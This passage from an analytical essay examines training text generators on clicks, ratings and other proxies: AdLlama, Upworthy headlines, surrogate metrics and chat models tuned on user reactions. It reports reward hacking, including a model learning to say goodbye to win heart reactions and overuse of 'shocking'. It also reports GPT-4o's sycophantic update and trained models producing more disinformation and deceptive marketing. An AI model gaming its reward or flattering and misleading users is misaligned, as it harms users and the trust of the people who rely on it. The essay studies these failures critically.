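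Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (about 19.9 each, compared with 16.8), while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. The extra variations also give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if AdLlama's texts were no better.

This effect is probably small. If an ad has three versions whose true click rates have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, a delivery system that always found the best version would beat the average one by 8.5%. With a fourth version, it would beat it by 10.3%. An 18.5% increase on three versions is about half a version, which would add roughly one percentage point. Better text remains the most likely explanation for most of the 6.7%.

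The 6.7% gain in click rates may seem large for a scorer with 57% pair accuracy. Under the normal model and the same 10% standard deviation, a firm using best-of-N would need more than 500 candidates to achieve it with that scorer, but only about six if the scorer's true accuracy was 67.5%.

When a firm uses scores to pick one text, its choice depends on that text's score, including the random error. PPO training uses scores for a very large number of texts, so random errors tend to cancel out and the generator learns habits that raise the score in general. If a clear call to action helps even slightly, the generator can learn to include one even when the scorer is weak. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so the generator also learns habits from those, such as writing ads that are too long.

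AdLlama is good evidence that moderate optimisation against a weak proxy can increase real clicks. It doesn't show how much optimisation is best, because Meta reported a live test of only one checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint might have done just as well, and later ones might have done better until the text began to get worse. It would be difficult to find the best checkpoint with live tests. Meta's test ran for ten weeks with almost 35,000 advertisers, and its confidence interval was still about 12 percentage points wide, so a similar test could not distinguish two checkpoints whose click rates differed by 2% or 3%.

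## What generated content becomes when it is trained on clicks

Late in AdLlama's training, Jiang and colleagues saw irrelevant or repetitive ads, which are easy to spot. A generator can also write fluent headlines but repeat a pattern, such as using one eye-catching word far more often than an editor would. Each headline may look fine alone, so the pattern shows up only when someone counts words across many of them.

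### How far the wording shifts

*From What Works to Why It Works*, by Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, provides the clearest measurement. They fine-tuned a language model on 23,437 of Upworthy's A/B-tested headlines, and the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole also became more common, and the vocabulary narrowed. In a slate of fifty candidates, most likely none would have contained "shocking" before this training, and about 22 would afterwards. A live test of that slate would send much of its traffic to near-copies.

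In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a talk on the same project, Sudhir (2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model overused its five most common words, and words outside the 500 most common nearly disappeared.

Counting one word can only confirm a habit somebody already suspects. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how to search for unknown ones. They gave 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama model to continue, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. They then ranked every word by the relative increase in its use from the first version to the second. "Nuanced" came first, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The first figure represents only one or two uses in 2.3 million words, so the increase is clear but the exact multiple is uncertain. The list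 also included words that seem to have risen by chance, such as "radar", so a person still has to review it.

Generated text can even stop being fluent when the score it is trained on is poor. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to raise a noisy sensationalism score, and it wrote "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", which scored 0.99996.

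Training on clicks can also change the claims in a text, which counting favourite words would not detect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences, with instructions to stay truthful. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. In a sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The size of the trade-off could be quite different with real readers. But a scoring model that reads only the headline can't check it against the article, and a false headline that gets clicks will still count as a winner.

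### Why a small advantage grows

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's standard method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on winner and loser pairs without a separate reward model. Given enough data and training, DPO would change the generator's original probabilities P₀(y) to

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the Bradley–Terry score implied by the pairs and β controls how far the generator may move. If a word adds δ to a headline's score and nothing else differs, the odds of the generator using that word are multiplied by e^(δ/β).

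The table starts from a word in 0.7% of headlines and uses a β of 0.1, a common setting:

| How often a headline with the word beats an equal one without it | Share of headlines with the word after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 52% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 65% | 77% |

A win rate of 61.5% would be enough to produce the 43.7% in the study. The study may have used a different β, and real training usually stops short of the end point assumed here, so the calculation shows only that the word needn't have had a large effect. DPO raises the probability of the entire winning headline, so "shocking" also becomes more likely when readers clicked because of something else that editors tended to put in the same headlines.

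The formula also treats the word's advantage as fixed, however often the generator uses it, which is probably the main mistake. If "shocking" was about as rare in Upworthy's own headlines as in the untrained model's, the tests measured its effect on readers who seldom saw it. The word can hardly stand out when it appears in 43.7% of headlines rather than 0.7%, and the training pairs contain no evidence about a site that uses it that often.

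Scoring models can exaggerate a preference in the same way. In Jung and An's Upworthy pairs, the longer headline tended to win. The difference in length had a correlation of 0.118 with the actual result and 0.162 with their pairwise comparator's choices. A comparator that has learned that longer headlines do slightly better can apply that rule in every close case, whereas readers followed it only some of the time.

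Juzek and Ward tested whether a slight human preference could explain the words Llama overuses. They showed recruits 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. Over 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of them 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant preference. By the formula above, with the same β, this would make such wording only about 2.6 times as likely. This preference can't account for an increase of more than 80 times unless the people who trained Llama had stronger preferences, or some other part of the training contributed.

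A habit can also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model was told to be nerdy.

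OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped the habit spread. A firm that trains each new generator on the winners of its latest tests runs the same risk. Even if "shocking" had no effect on clicks, about 44% of the winners from the fine-tuned Upworthy model would contain it, and a generator trained to imitate those winners would learn to use it just as often.

### Giving the generator reasons

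Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's remedy is to tell the generator why headlines win while training it on which ones won. They call this knowledge-guided alignment, and it has four steps:

1. A language model reads a small batch of winner and loser pairs and proposes reasons for the results. A reason might be that the headline leaves a gap in the reader's knowledge, builds the story around a protagonist or includes a detail that matters to the audience.
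2. The researchers check each hypothesis by its effect on the quality of generated headlines across the whole training set.
3. A search over combinations picks the set of hypotheses that works best together.
4. The chosen hypotheses become a block of text, K, and the researchers fine-tune the generator with K as part of its input.

The second step matters because a language model can generate an explanation for any result, even one due to chance. Sudhir's talk illustrates the data with two headlines about the death penalty. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions, and a rival about the execution of innocent people got 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the 38% difference in click rate to framing, but it may be due to chance, since two equally good headlines would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time. A hypothesis drawn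 from this pair is trustworthy only if it also helps on many other pairs.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou describe β as limiting how far the generator moves and K as limiting where it moves. K may do this because it already explains part of the difference between winners and losers. If K includes the claim that readers respond to an unanswered question, the generator can make the winners more likely by following it, which leaves less of the difference for a word like "shocking" to explain.

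In *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, Sudhir (2026) contrasts such "generalizable principles" with surface correlations. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a rule about protagonists can also get credit for the effect of something that happens to accompany them. Checking a rule by the quality of the resulting headlines also requires a measure of quality, which is itself a proxy. Still, a person can read K, question a rule and delete it, which is much harder to do with a pattern stored in a model's weights.

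The method reduced clickbait and hyperbole and preserved more of the vocabulary, although K didn't target any of these directly. The gains were largest when training data were scarce, and Sudhir reports a strong result with a quarter of the tests. Sudhir also suggests that a firm without A/B tests could write K from published research or its managers' experience. That looks less promising, because neither human expertise nor a language model's existing knowledge improved every measure in the study.

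### What raters preferred

Human evaluators preferred the knowledge-guided headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time (p < 0.001). Excluding all other answers, the split was about 55% to 45%. An earlier version had a larger lead. According to ScienceBlog, about 150 participants chose its headlines as best 44% of the time, while standard AI headlines and the human originals each got around 30%.

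These results show that people liked the headlines more, but not that they would click on them more. In the surveys by Ye and colleagues, students' preferences matched the click results only about half the time. Raters also read more carefully than people scrolling past, and may mark down a word like "shocking" that would have made them click while scrolling. ScienceBlog reports that participants found the standard AI headlines catchy but suspicious. If people click on catchy headlines and only become suspicious later, the standard headlines could win a live test despite losing with raters.

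The comparison is still useful to a publisher that cares how readers perceive its headlines. But a firm that wants to know whether knowledge-guided training reduces clicks would have to run both generators on live traffic.

### Penalties, variety and review

Other remedies act on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it constrains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-guided training | The reasons the generator follows | A wrong reason that fits the data |
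| Clickbait penalty | Wording that a classifier recognises as clickbait | Overused words that the classifier accepts |
| Diversity reward | Similarity among texts for one ad | The same phrase in many different ads |
| Human review | The texts that reviewers see | A habit visible only across many texts |

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, apply a penalty while the generator is writing. They regard clickbait as an ordinary device taken too far. A headline may hold back a detail to create interest, for example, but becomes clickbait if it holds back the main fact. For each possible next word w, their system calculates

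adjusted log probability = log P(w) + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait

up to a constant, where two small classifiers supply the engagement and clickbait scores. With λ₂ = 1, the value in their examples, a word that raises the clickbait score from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.45 times as likely relative to the alternatives. The penalty is therefore fairly mild.

The published examples don't clearly support the method. Without the penalty, the system headlined a story about encryption "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy." With it, the headline became "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets." The second seems more sensational, since it adds closed doors and secrets. The clickbait classifier separated its test headlines almost perfectly, but all the clickbait in that test consisted of plain Reuters headlines rewritten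 by GPT-4o-mini. The classifier may have learned to recognise that model's exaggerations. Aperstein and colleagues report no human ratings or live results.

*From What Works to Why It Works* also tried penalising clickbait directly, but this didn't improve all of its measures at the same time. Like AdLlama's length penalty, a clickbait penalty targets only one known fault.

*RELATE* (2026), a paper on training a generator of advertising text, found that models tend to settle on a few high-scoring words and sentence templates. To reduce this repetition, it adds a diversity reward for avoiding templates. Another reward, based partly on past violations, discourages exaggerated or misleading claims.

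Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quality*, describe a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content-sharing platform, that writes several headlines for each ad at once. The reward is the average of five parts, which cover diversity, quality, predicted click rate, the number of headlines and their format. The diversity part is

(1 − overlap + style coverage) / 2

where overlap measures the word sequences that the headlines share, and style coverage is the share of 16 predefined styles that they include. Without this part, style coverage fell from 63% to 49% and overlap more than doubled from a low level. Surprisingly, removing the click reward also made the headlines more alike, and style coverage fell to 47%. Training on predicted clicks evidently doesn't have to narrow a generator's output when another reward protects variety, though these are differences between single versions of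 the system.

Xiaohongshu generated 30 headlines per ad and showed each user the one closest to that user's profile. In a live test, the full system raised the click-through rate by 1.4%, while a simpler generator raised it by 0.7%. The gain reflects the whole system, including the matching of headlines to users. Still, it shows that variety can be commercially useful, because a platform can't match different headlines to different people if all 30 are alike.

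This reward compares only headlines written for the same ad. A generator could earn the full reward for variety while using the word "shocking" in one headline of every set of thirty. If a scoring model then picked that headline each time, every published ad would contain the word. Firms should therefore measure variety across the texts they publish as well as within each set of candidates.

Xiaohongshu also requires advertisers to approve headlines before use, and keeps a blacklist for removing bad ones quickly. Wang and colleagues don't measure the effect of this review. The review should catch a false claim about a product, because the advertiser knows the product. It is less likely to catch an overused word, because an advertiser who approves a single headline can't tell that thousands of others contain the same word. An editor who read twenty headlines from the "shocking" generator would,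 on average, see the word in about nine of them and would almost certainly notice it. Reviewers should therefore see headlines in batches drawn from many articles.

### When readers want the striking headline

Some changes in style are what the firm wanted. If readers want concrete, personal headlines and editors write too few of them, a good generator should write more. In Jung and An's pairs, headlines with digits and first-person words tended to win, while emphasis had no clear effect. They cite a study in which numerals raised Upworthy's click-through rate by 5.2% after statistical controls. According to the study's title, numerals also made headlines seem more informative and easier to remember. Suppressing digits because the trained generator uses more of them would make the headlines worse.

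A firm can use changes in word frequency to find wording to check, but not to determine whether that wording is a mistake. Even "shocking" can accurately describe a story. When OpenAI searched its training data for other overused animal words, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A live test can help to settle this if it measures what readers do after they click. The firm could take headlines with "shocking", write versions that differ only in that word, and show each version to randomly chosen readers. Here is one possible result, with invented numbers:

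| Per 1,000 impressions | Plain version | "Shocking" version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 15 | 20 |
| Readers who stay for at least 30 seconds | 9 | 8 |

In this case, a scoring model that gives "shocking" a higher score predicts clicks correctly, but clicks are a poor guide to what readers want. If 12 readers had stayed instead of 8, the change to the striking style would have served readers better. If the striking version had drawn no more clicks than the plain one, the scoring model would be wrong about clicks.

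The second row counts readers per impression because the two versions attract different people. A striking headline may draw in casual readers who soon leave, which lowers the average reading time per click even if everyone else reads as much as before. Detecting the difference between 9 and 8 would take about 130,000 impressions per version, but these can be spread across many articles, such as 200 articles with 650 impressions per version each.

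This test measures the word's effect at its current frequency. To find out whether the effect depends on rarity, the firm would have to assign readers, not headlines, to two groups. One group would see "shocking" in about 0.7% of headlines and the other in about 44%. If the word increases clicks in the first group but not in the second, readers respond to it when it is rare, and the problem is that the generator uses it too often.

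## Changes over time and the gap between clicks and longer-term goals

A score can go wrong even if nobody searches hard for texts that exploit its errors. Readers change, as do the posts and products that the text describes, so a model trained in spring may mispredict what people open in autumn. A score can also keep predicting clicks correctly while the business suffers, because clicks aren't the firm's longer-term goal. New test results can fix an outdated model, but they don't solve this second problem.

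### Nextdoor's daily check

Nextdoor sets aside two groups of users whose subject lines the reward model doesn't choose. One group always gets the post's opening words as the subject line, and the other always gets one written by ChatGPT. Every day, Zeng and colleagues compare the two groups' clicks on a sample of posts and count how often the reward model would have picked the subject line that got more clicks. If its accuracy has dropped by more than 10%, they conclude that users' preferences or the posts themselves have changed, and they retrain the model on the new data.

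This retraining threshold is loose. The model's accuracy started at 66.85%, while always choosing the opening words would have been right about 59% of the time. A 10% drop would take the model to about 60%, or to 57% if the threshold is in percentage points. Either way, the model could lose nearly all its advantage over always choosing the opening words before anyone retrained it. A better trigger would compare the two methods on the same day's posts.

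A tighter threshold requires more data. With 50 pairs a day, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a ten-point drop about once every two weeks. With 500 pairs a day, the standard error is 2.1 points.

The held-back groups also reduce total sessions. In Nextdoor's live test, sessions were 2.8% below the old rule with ChatGPT's lines alone and 1% above it with the reward model. Zeng and colleagues don't give the size of their groups, but if each contained 10% of users, Nextdoor would lose about 0.5% of its sessions, half of what the reward model gains. Smaller groups would lose fewer sessions but give worse labels. A typical post goes out in 600 emails, so a 10% group would receive 60 of them and click on about three.

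Nextdoor could pool all the posts for which the model ranks ChatGPT's line higher and compare the two groups' total clicks on them. This would show whether the model's selections still gain clicks, without requiring a reliable winner for any single post.

### How quickly a scoring model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel*, which describes the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, shows how quickly accuracy can drop. Meta's annotators regularly compared pairs of chat responses, and the engineers retrained their preference model on each new batch. The table shows each model's pair accuracy on four batches from 2024:

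| Model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model was 11 to 16 points less accurate on the next batch than on its own latest batch. Part of this gap may arise because models do better on familiar data. But the annotators' guidelines hardly changed, so new kinds of conversations and responses are a more likely cause than changes in taste. The September model also got no worse after October, which suggests a sudden mismatch with new material rather than a gradual decline. A firm that replaces its generator should probably retrain its scoring model at the same time.

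A change over time does little harm to a ranking if it shifts every candidate's click rate by about the same amount. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to predict click rates for Upworthy headlines. They used the site's earlier tests to convert these predictions into realistic click rates, then checked the results on later tests. Their linear conversion was 0.20 percentage points too low on average, a large error when typical rates are around 1.5%. Yet the error in the estimated effect of phrasing a headline as a question was at most 0.013 points with any of their methods, because much of the change over time had affected both headlines in a test equally and so cancelled out. A firm can ignore such a change if it only ranks headlines, but not if it uses the predicted click rates as starting estimates for a bandit.

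### What the rejected text would have earned

Outside the held-back groups, Nextdoor records clicks only for the line it sends. Suppose the model chooses a post's opening words and they get a click rate of 5%. ChatGPT's line might have got 7%, but Nextdoor can't tell that from its log. Nextdoor can therefore notice when the model overrates a line, because it sends the line and sees the low click rate, but not when the model underrates one, because nobody receives it.

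Retraining on this log doesn't correct the mistake. If the model scores questions too low, Nextdoor will send only the few that score well for some other reason, so the next training set will contain few questions, and those will be unusual. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model can't correct itself, because it chooses a line once for each post and never scores it again. They suggest rescoring each post daily with the latest clicks, but this would reveal the better line only if some users still received each line.

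In the email experiment by Lee and colleagues, Meta sent all 50 texts, so it could see how badly the highest-scored one did compared with the rest. If it had sent only that text, it would have had no other open rates from the same campaign for comparison.

A simple remedy is to send the rejected text to a small random share of users. If each user gets it with probability p, the estimated number of clicks if everyone had received it is

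sum of (clicks on the rejected text / p)

Suppose a firm sends 200,000 emails with p = 5%. About 10,000 people get the rejected line, and if 700 of them click, the estimate for sending that line to everyone is 700/0.05 = 14,000 clicks, or 7%. The standard error is about 0.26 percentage points. If the rejected line is in fact 10% worse than the chosen one, the experiment reduces total clicks by only 0.5%. For a post that goes out 600 times, 5% is just 30 emails, so Nextdoor would have to combine data from many posts.

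AdLlama's training included no such experiment. Jiang and colleagues trained it in a single round on the results of old ads, which they list as a limitation. Feeding the results of generated ads back into training would help the model keep up with new trends. Generated ads could also test formats that advertisers had never used, which might reveal something absent from past ads.

### Novelty and the system's own output

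A new style may get extra clicks because it is new. Suppose it raises the click rate by 10% at first, and this advantage halves every week. A seven-day test would show an average lift of 7.2%, a ten-week test 1.4%, and a year-long test 0.3%. A scoring model trained on week-long tests would learn to predict the 7.2% lift.

Meta tested each version of its chat characters for seven days. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that engagement rose over many versions, but says that model updates don't account for all of this growth. It gives no long-term result for any single version. To check for a novelty effect, a firm can keep a small random group on the old system for several months. It can also compare people who have just started seeing the new style with those who have seen it for weeks.

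Regular retraining keeps a model up to date, but more and more of the new data then comes from the system itself. The reward model's scores could then replace users' behaviour as the training signal. Zeng and colleagues propose training a future generator on the subject lines that the reward model picks from several candidates. If the reward model overrates a phrase, the generator will learn to write it more often, even if no user has clicked on it. Data from the held-back groups are safer because the reward model did not influence what those users received.

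A habit can also persist after engineers remove the reward for it. In an experiment on Meta's chat characters, engineers deleted all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to earlier turns in the training conversations, whose style the chat model copied and then exaggerated. The engineers now clean up repetitive phrases and broken formatting in those conversations and in other training examples, and repetitive phrases in live chats have fallen by 60%. A subject-line generator whose prompt includes recent successful lines could develop habits in the same way.

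### From opens to retention

Someone who opens an email may then click, buy something and remain a customer for years. The subject line mainly affects whether people open the email, and the later steps depend increasingly on the message, the product and the price. Each later step is also rarer or slower to measure.

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on clicks as a stand-in for purchases because clicks are more frequent, so a change in them can be detected with less data. Suppose 3% of people who see an ad click and 2% of those who click go on to buy, so 0.06% of viewers buy. Detecting a 10% lift would then take about 53,000 impressions per version for clicks and about 2.7 million for purchases. Clicks are therefore a reasonable choice for training labels.

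Measuring success by clicks is harder to justify. Jiang and colleagues call AdLlama's 6.7% increase in click-through rate a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report no purchases. If the people behind the extra clicks buy half as often as earlier clickers, purchases rise by about 3.4%. If better text also persuades people who would have clicked anyway, purchases could rise by more than 6.7%. Nextdoor's live test is more informative here because the company trained its model on clicks but measured visits, weekly users and advertising revenue.

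### When a stand-in measure is enough

Statisticians call a stand-in measure a surrogate. Let W be the version of the text that a person receives, S the surrogate, Y the outcome that matters and X what the firm already knows about the person. The surrogacy condition is

E[Y | W, X, S] = E[Y | X, S]

This condition means that once the firm knows whether someone clicked, knowing which subject line they received doesn't improve its prediction of whether they will stay. The text can affect retention only by changing whether people click. Persson and colleagues use the condition to ask when a language model's predictions can replace human responses in an experiment, but it also applies when clicks replace retention.

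They also require comparability, meaning the relation between surrogate and outcome must be the same in the new setting as in the data used to learn it. A relation learned from loyal customers in December may not hold for new ones in August, so a change of audience can make a surrogate unreliable, just as it can a scoring model. If both conditions hold, the firm can predict each person's outcome from the surrogate and compare the average predictions for the two versions.

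Here is an invented example in which the first condition fails. From past newsletters, a publisher knows that 90% of people who click are still subscribed a month later, compared with 80% of those who don't. It then tests a plain subject line against a striking one:

| | Plain line | Striking line |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 5% | 8% |
| Clickers still subscribed after a month | 90% | 82% |
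| Others still subscribed after a month | 80% | 80% |
| Retention predicted from clicks | 80.50% | 80.80% |
| Actual retention | 80.50% | 80.16% |

Clicks rise by 60%, and the publisher predicts that retention will rise by 0.3 percentage points. Instead it falls by 0.34 points.

Retention among clickers could fall simply because a striking line attracts casual readers. If three more readers in every hundred clicked, each with the usual 80% chance of staying, retention among clickers would fall to 86.25%, while overall retention would remain at 80.5%. The publisher's prediction would still be wrong, because the publisher assumes that getting someone to click makes them as loyal as the people who already clicked. In the table, overall retention falls too, so the striking line must have driven away some people who would otherwise have stayed.

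The publisher could easily miss the fall in retention. Detecting it would take about 214,000 people per version and a month's wait, while about 1,100 per version would be enough to detect the rise in clicks.

Persson and colleagues propose a test that can detect a bad surrogate if the firm has past experiments that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The firm first uses one part of the data to learn how the surrogate relates to the outcome. On another part, it calculates the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes for each version and divides this by its standard error. In the example, with 100,000 people per version, the average difference is zero for the plain line. For the striking line, it is 80.16 − 80.80 = −0.64 points, which is about five standard errors below zero, since the standard error is about 0.13. The publisher should stop using clicks to predict retention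 for such lines.

A surrogate that passes the test may still fail on a new kind of text. If the publisher had only ever compared plain subject lines, its data could not have shown the problem with the striking one. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the surrogate worked for two old treatments but underestimated the effect of a new one, which was 0.72, by 0.14. The simulation is a poor illustration, because the estimate for the old treatments was also off by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30. But the argument doesn't depend on the simulation, since past data can't reveal an effect that no past text had. This is a serious limitation for firms that use a generator to find styles their writers haven't tried.

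Their results on Upworthy show that even click prediction is only partly solved. In 417 tests that compared a question with a non-question, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. The best correction raised this to 0.079 points, still about a third too small, though the remaining gap could be due to chance.

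A firm that uses such predictions to improve retention relies on two surrogates. The model's score must capture the effect on clicks, and clicks must capture the effect on retention. Persson and colleagues therefore still recommend testing new treatments on real people, with a larger pilot when a wrong launch would do more harm.

### Chat assistants tuned on user reactions

Companies that run chat assistants have trained models on user reactions, and some have published the results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can add to a response. *CharacterFlywheel* covers Meta's entertainment characters, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains a failed update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

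| Model | Signal used in training | Measures in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | Predicted Love reactions, with scores for helpfulness and safety | Love reactions |
| Meta's characters | Mainly annotators' judgments of which response is more engaging | How often and how much people used the characters over seven days |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other rewards | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns |

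Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlate with retention. New users who loved a 10 percentage point higher share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This compares different users, so it doesn't show that more lovable responses make users stay. The publisher's forecast has the same weakness.

Across ten versions of the assistant, none trained directly for Love reactions, the scoring model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions. Han and colleagues then used the score to train two new versions, giving it a small weight in one and three times that weight in the other. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one.

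Users love only about one response in 1,000, so a 28% increase in that rate adds 0.028 percentage points. Even if the relation with retention were entirely causal, this would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no effect on retention and leave training for it to future work. They also warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual responses.

Other measures got worse. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one, and the large-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice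 as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye more often instead of learning to hold the pleasant conversations that led people to add hearts.

Meta's engineers saw similar problems with its characters. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. The engineers used predictions of thumbs-up ratings, and of whether the user would reply within ten minutes, only to help choose training examples, rather than training on them directly.

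Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, the average amount of use among people who used them. Depth alone can mislead. If half the users send 2 messages and half send 20, the average is 11, but if all the light users leave, it rises to 20 although nobody is chatting more. In Meta's most successful versions, breadth and depth rose together, so a loss of light users probably doesn't explain the gains in depth.

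Version 12 was the exception. The preference model trained on user conversations scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any release. In the live test, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A second preference model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The failure was over-optimisation, and the live test revealed it because Meta measured what people did rather than the preference score. The engineers now treat a large gap between the two models as a warning and aim for win rates below 65%.

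OpenAI got no such warning from its live test of a GPT-4o update. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response.

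OpenAI's early assessment is that the new reward for thumbs-up ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Several changes went into the update at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause. The test result may have been right, since users may well have preferred each flattering answer when they read it. But OpenAI had trained the model on user ratings and then relied partly on user ratings to check it, and such ratings can't show whether pleasing users does harm.

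In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That aim is sensible, but long-term satisfaction takes time to observe, so OpenAI would probably need another surrogate to train on. More immediately, it decided to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

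### Competing for a simulated audience

In El and Zou's study, a model wrote two messages for each product, political candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose one message. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on the messages most of this audience preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

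El and Zou's trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests with the original, which they report as a 7.5% gain in engagement. This figure does not measure time spent on posts. The share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's trained versions also won more often on social media, but the share of their posts with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with one training method and to 5.53% with the other. Across all the tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm.

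El and Zou present this as a trade-off between success and honesty, but some of their results don't fit. With the simpler method, Qwen gained almost nothing in the sales task, winning 50.08% of contests, yet the share of its pitches with misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The widely quoted figures of 6.3% more sales and 14.0% more deception also come from two different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the version with 14.0% more misrepresentation gained 5.9 points.

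In the one check with real people, participants saw pairs of product descriptions from the original and trained Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests that the simulated shoppers were a fair guide to which pitch people find more persuasive. The check doesn't show what those people would have bought, or whether they would have come back to a seller whose description turned out to be false.
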